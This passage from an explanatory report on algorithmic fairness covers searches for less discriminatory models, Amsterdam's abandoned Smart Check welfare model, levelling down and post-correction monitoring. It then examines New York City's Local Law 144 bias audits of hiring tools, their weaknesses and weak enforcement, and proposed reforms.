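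Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, although finding one close to it need not. They tested a simple search, retraining a random forest up to 100 times on random samples of a standard income data set and picking the version with the smallest gap on a second set of records. On a third set, the gap was smaller on average than without the search, and the model was no less useful. The third set is essential because, with enough attempts, someone can always find a model that looks accurate and fair on the records used to choose it.

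A company also needs to know when to stop searching for a model with a smaller gap. If retraining is random, each of 61 models is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the last one beats the other 60 is 1/61, or 1.6%. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a stopping rule based on this idea. The company decides in advance what a smaller gap is worth to it and what another model costs to train, then stops when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost. The method calculates an upper limit on that improvement, which the company could show to a court. On credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough in every case, after which each new model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

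This certificate covers only one way of searching. A company could retrain the same flawed design 1,000 times and never try a better target or different inputs. Data and computing power also limit what it can find. Cen and colleagues build on earlier research in which the lowest achievable error falls roughly in line with

1/N^α + 1/D^β,

where N is the size of the model, D is the number of training examples, and α and β are positive constants. In their analysis, more data or a larger model lowers the whole Pareto frontier, with diminishing returns. If β were 0.5, halving the second term would take four times as much data. An employer with 2,000 records may therefore find no good alternative where a vendor with millions could, and a court would have to decide whose resources to take as the standard.

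### Stop using the system: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these steps before it abandoned a model called Smart Check. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a higher proportion of faulty applications. Two journalism groups published accounts of the attempt: Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

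The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that an enforcement employee would check the model's results.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged for investigation. The first version failed on this metric, as figures from Lighthouse Reports show:

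| First version | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The gap is reversed in the last row, where a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The choice of metric also left some unfairness in place. Even if the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

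The city reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities whose cases deserved investigation and less to those whose cases didn't, and did the reverse for applicants with non-Western nationalities. In tests, this nearly equalised the chosen metric between the two groups, but their shares of mistaken flags moved further apart. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, and the city had not checked results for parents.

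In 2023, the city ran a live pilot on almost 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, so it is unclear how direct that comparison was.

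A threshold that was too low could explain the extra flags. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14.6% of the women and 12% of the men, the difference would have a z-score of only about 1.5, below the usual 1.96 cutoff for statistical significance.

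The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but he could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

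Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed on both fairness and effectiveness and its mistakes affected people with little money. But the city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Before suspending a model, an organisation should measure the process that will replace it, and correct that process too if it shows a similar gap.

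### When equality makes a group worse off

A common objection to fairness metrics is that a company can meet them by making one group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The employer could equalise selection rates by cutting group A's selections from 500 to 300. About 160 suitable people would lose their interviews, and nobody in group B would gain one.

Narla found something similar in data from Lending Club, an online lender. Before the correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but they had risen from less than 4% to about 40% in every quarter. The actual default rate was 20%. The fairness constraint may not be the only cause of the increase, since the program also changed the trade-off between missed defaults and false alarms. A lender that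 reported only the ratio would still seem to have helped low-income borrowers, even though it would be refusing many more of them.

Defenders of fairness metrics can reply that places are often limited, so one group can gain only if another loses. If the employer has 800 interviews and gives each group 400, group A loses 80 suitable candidates from the shortlist and group B gains 20. This is not levelling down, because group B benefits, though the employer may think a net loss of 60 suitable candidates is too large. Defenders can also argue that sharing a burden equally has value in itself. Amsterdam, for example, wanted no group to suffer more than its share of wrongful investigations. That aim is reasonable, but it is little comfort to someone whom the city investigates only to even out the figures.

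A better reply is that a company can choose how to meet a metric. The employer can close a gap by finding more of the suitable people in the worse-off group, and its risk plan can rule out levelling down by setting a floor for every group, such as a true positive rate of 75%, as well as a maximum gap. The objection is therefore a good reason to have goals besides equality, but not to stop measuring gaps.

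### What to measure after a change

After any of these corrections, the employer should repeat the original test on people whose records it did not use to make the change. It should also measure:

- the rates for each group, as well as the gap or ratio between them, to detect levelling down;
- the metrics that the risk plan gave up, since the correction may have enlarged those gaps;
- groups that the correction did not target, including combinations. Before Amsterdam's pilot, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off;
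- the total number of people selected and the model's accuracy, compared with both the old version and the process without a model;
- an outcome that does not come from the same past decisions as the target, if one is available.

A live trial should follow, in which people check the model's decisions before they take effect. The employer should calculate in advance how many cases the trial needs, because one with too few could make a successful correction look like a failure, or the reverse.

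Monitoring then has to continue, since the applicants may change even if the model doesn't. Narla suggests keeping a running total of each period's excess over a limit. The limit is 11 points, made up of a 10-point gap and 1 point of leeway, and an alert is triggered when the total passes 10 points. A gap of 13 points every month would add 2 points a month and trigger an alert in the sixth month, while a single month at 13 points would not. Narla tested this only on simulated changes. Nine of the 21 corrected models triggered an alert almost at once, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. The employer in the example would need a lower limit to match its 5-point tolerance.

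## Yearly audits under New York City's hiring law

Most employers can choose whether to monitor a model in this way, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. The law is the best available test of whether regular audits protect applicants.

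### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, classifies or ranks people and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to the city's summary, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, such a tool can be used only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The auditor must be independent. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to a law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

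*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of the audits, explains that the required calculation depends on the tool. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it only scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. The auditor reports the resulting impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

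The median score can differ from the cutoff an employer uses. In the detailed scores from earlier sections, the median is 0.2. Half of group A and 30% of group B score above it, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.6. If the employer interviewed everyone who scored above 0.1, it would select all of group A and half of group B, for a ratio of 0.5, but the audit would still report 0.6.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. If groups A and B were two racial groups, the employer could publish its ratio of 0.6 and keep using the model without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law also doesn't require results by age, disability or pregnancy. It doesn't require auditors to check whether the people selected can do the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have good ratios.

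Auditors may pool records from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the employer's 2,000 applicants were pooled with 18,000 from other employers, and the tool selected half of each group among those 18,000. The pooled selection rates would be 50% for group A and 48% for group B. The employer could then post an impact ratio of 0.96, even though the ratio among its own applicants was 0.6. Pooling hid such gaps in the pymetrics data. According to Gerchick and colleagues, readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

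### How few employers published anything

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

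These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

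Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, but it could help someone suing under federal law. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

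### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the nine low ratios in the Cornell study, because the reports in that study had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-White group at less than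 four-fifths of the White rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

Auditors did not always follow the definition of the impact ratio. Since the highest rate is the denominator, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of audits reported at least one that did. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue's tools. Some of DCI's audits for different employers also contained identical results, possibly because they drew on the same pooled data.

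The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of reports used it. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores have no connection with race or sex, so every group will have the same rate, apart from chance variation, however biased the real tool may be. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups, but neither result shows how the tool would treat applicants.

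Many audits also lacked basic facts. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find the job concerned.

### What missing data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those with complete records. New York's rules exclude them from the ratios but require the auditor to state how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues used these numbers to calculate how far the true ratios could be from the published ones.

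Their method assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question. If the group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have missing data, then

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper limit if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest published selection rate gives the limits for the impact ratio.

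Suppose a corrected version of the hiring model selects 500 of 1,000 known applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B. The audit reports an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their group. The limits for group B are

450/1,200 = 37.5%, for an impact ratio of 0.75, and

650/1,200 = 54.2%, for an impact ratio of 1.08.

The model could therefore fail the four-fifths rule, or it could favour group B. This calculation holds group A's rate at 50%, so it isn't a strict worst case, but the strict minimum here also rounds to 0.75.

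The missing people probably don't all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they split in the same proportions as the known applicants, which puts 100 of the 200 in group B. Group B's selection rate is then between 450/1,100 and 550/1,100, which gives impact ratios of 0.82 and 1.00, and the model passes at both limits.

Among the published ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could make this calculation, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% did under the second. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published. The first assumption is extreme, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that 70% of the results were failures. The second may be too generous, because people who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who state it.

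For very small groups, missing records can make the ratio meaningless. If a tool selected five of ten known Native Hawaiian applicants and another 200 applicants had missing demographic data, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. BABL AI declared that a tool had "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the firm in which a tool failed. Clients whose tools failed might have kept their reports private, so the absence of published failures doesn't prove that the firm's audits were lenient.

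### Auditors' independence and access

Auditors described many of these problems to Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most interviewees approved of the law's aims but thought it ineffective.

The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but does not specify who is qualified to audit or what else auditors may sell to a client. Some employers had one department audit another and called it independent. Many auditors worked for companies they already knew, and some sold advice on preparing for an audit or reducing bias. One auditor said that working closely with clients improved the clients' data, which made a better audit possible. Others who sold advice, such as help preparing for audits, declined to call themselves auditors because they thought an independent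 auditor should not give advice. US law prohibits financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit, and two interviewees cited this as a stricter model.

Getting data was often harder than analysing it. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records. Auditors described confidentiality agreements and long negotiations. The guidance also had so little detail on choosing a sample that one auditor said someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

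Auditors reported that some in their profession still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban on inferred data. One client had no records of sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. An estimate of the total number of women can't show whether the tool selected them less often than men.

### Weak enforcement

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the law required one.

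In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's auditors had called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. They wrote for DCI, which sells the bias audits the law requires and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

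The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had used neither. The state's count could also understate non-compliance across the city, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, which left out employers that had published nothing.

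The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult technical experts and check that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to search systematically for violations that nobody had reported, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

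The main changes in 2026 have been to the department. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October. The department is now better equipped to look for employers that haven't published a required audit, but it is too early to tell whether it will do so.

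### Whether the audits reduced bias

Yearly audits should show whether a tool improves. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a 2024 report on the same tools. In almost all the pairs, both reports used the same auditor and type of data. Some 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the period the previous audit covered. Others used newer records, sometimes mixed with old ones.

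Even a clear change between two reports would be hard to interpret. Suppose a tool's lowest impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85. The vendor might have corrected the model, but the audit might also have covered different jobs or employers, or more applicants might have withheld their race. Without a version number, a reader often can't tell whether the tool changed. If the second audit reused the first year's records, a similar ratio would not be evidence of how the tool performed recently.

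None of these studies found evidence that the audits reduced bias. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design prevents anyone from finding out, because researchers can't see which employers use covered tools or which results they withhold. A convincing test would need results for the same tool and the same jobs before and after an audit, ideally compared with those of similar employers outside the city. It would also need to cover employers that stopped using a tool. One employer told the researchers that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Dropping a tool removes its bias from those decisions, but applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace it are fairer.

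### The case for the law

Defenders of the law can point out that the public had almost no figures on commercial hiring tools before 2023. Anyone can now read selection rates for dozens of them, and many employers published ratios below 0.8 even though they had reasons not to. Critics depend on the law too. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data only because the law required auditors to report how much was missing.

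The law may also have changed what happens inside companies. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tool. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients first denied a bad result, then despaired, and finally accepted it. Others said the audits had started wider discussions of responsible AI. Another interviewee saw the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

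This is a good argument for keeping the requirement to measure. It is a weaker argument for treating the audits as a safeguard, because Local Law 144 requires measurement every year but sets no limit on acceptable disparities and requires nobody to act on the results. The evidence of changes inside companies also comes largely from people who sell audits or related services.

### Changes that researchers recommend

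The three research teams agree on a central public register of audits. Their other proposals address different faults:

| Fault | Recommended change | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it | Wright and colleagues |
| Employers replace old audits, and formats vary | Keep every audit online in a standard format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data | Gerchick and colleagues |
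| Pooled data and the median hide how an employer uses a tool | Explain how the auditor combined the data, and report gaps across the whole range of scores | Gerchick and colleagues |
| The law covers only race and sex | Add characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Auditors lack common standards and reliable access to data | Define independence, create an oversight body and give auditors legal protection when they collect data | Groves and colleagues |
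| Vendors have no duties | Consider requiring vendors or hiring platforms to arrange audits | Groves and colleagues |
| Applicants can't compare the tool with human reviewers | Report results for the alternative process as well | Wright and colleagues |

Some of these changes would take little work. For example, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report how many people with missing data the tool selected, a number the employer already has. In the worked example, suppose the model selected 90 of the 200 people who did not state their group. At most 110 of those 200 could then be rejected members of group B, so the lower limit for group B's selection rate would be 450/1,110, or 40.5%. With group A's rate still at 50%, the lowest possible impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.81.

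A minimum impact ratio is more controversial. Wright and colleagues suggest setting one, even if it has to be arbitrary and blunt, because an employer may now run less risk by hiding a bad result than by publishing it. But a minimum would do little good while employers can pool their data. The employer in the earlier example would pass easily with its pooled ratio of 0.96, and its own applicants would be no better off.

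The most useful first step is probably to extend the law to every tool that scores or ranks applicants and to require registration. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. With both changes, an inspector who found such a tool in use could check the register, and a missing entry would be evidence of a violation.
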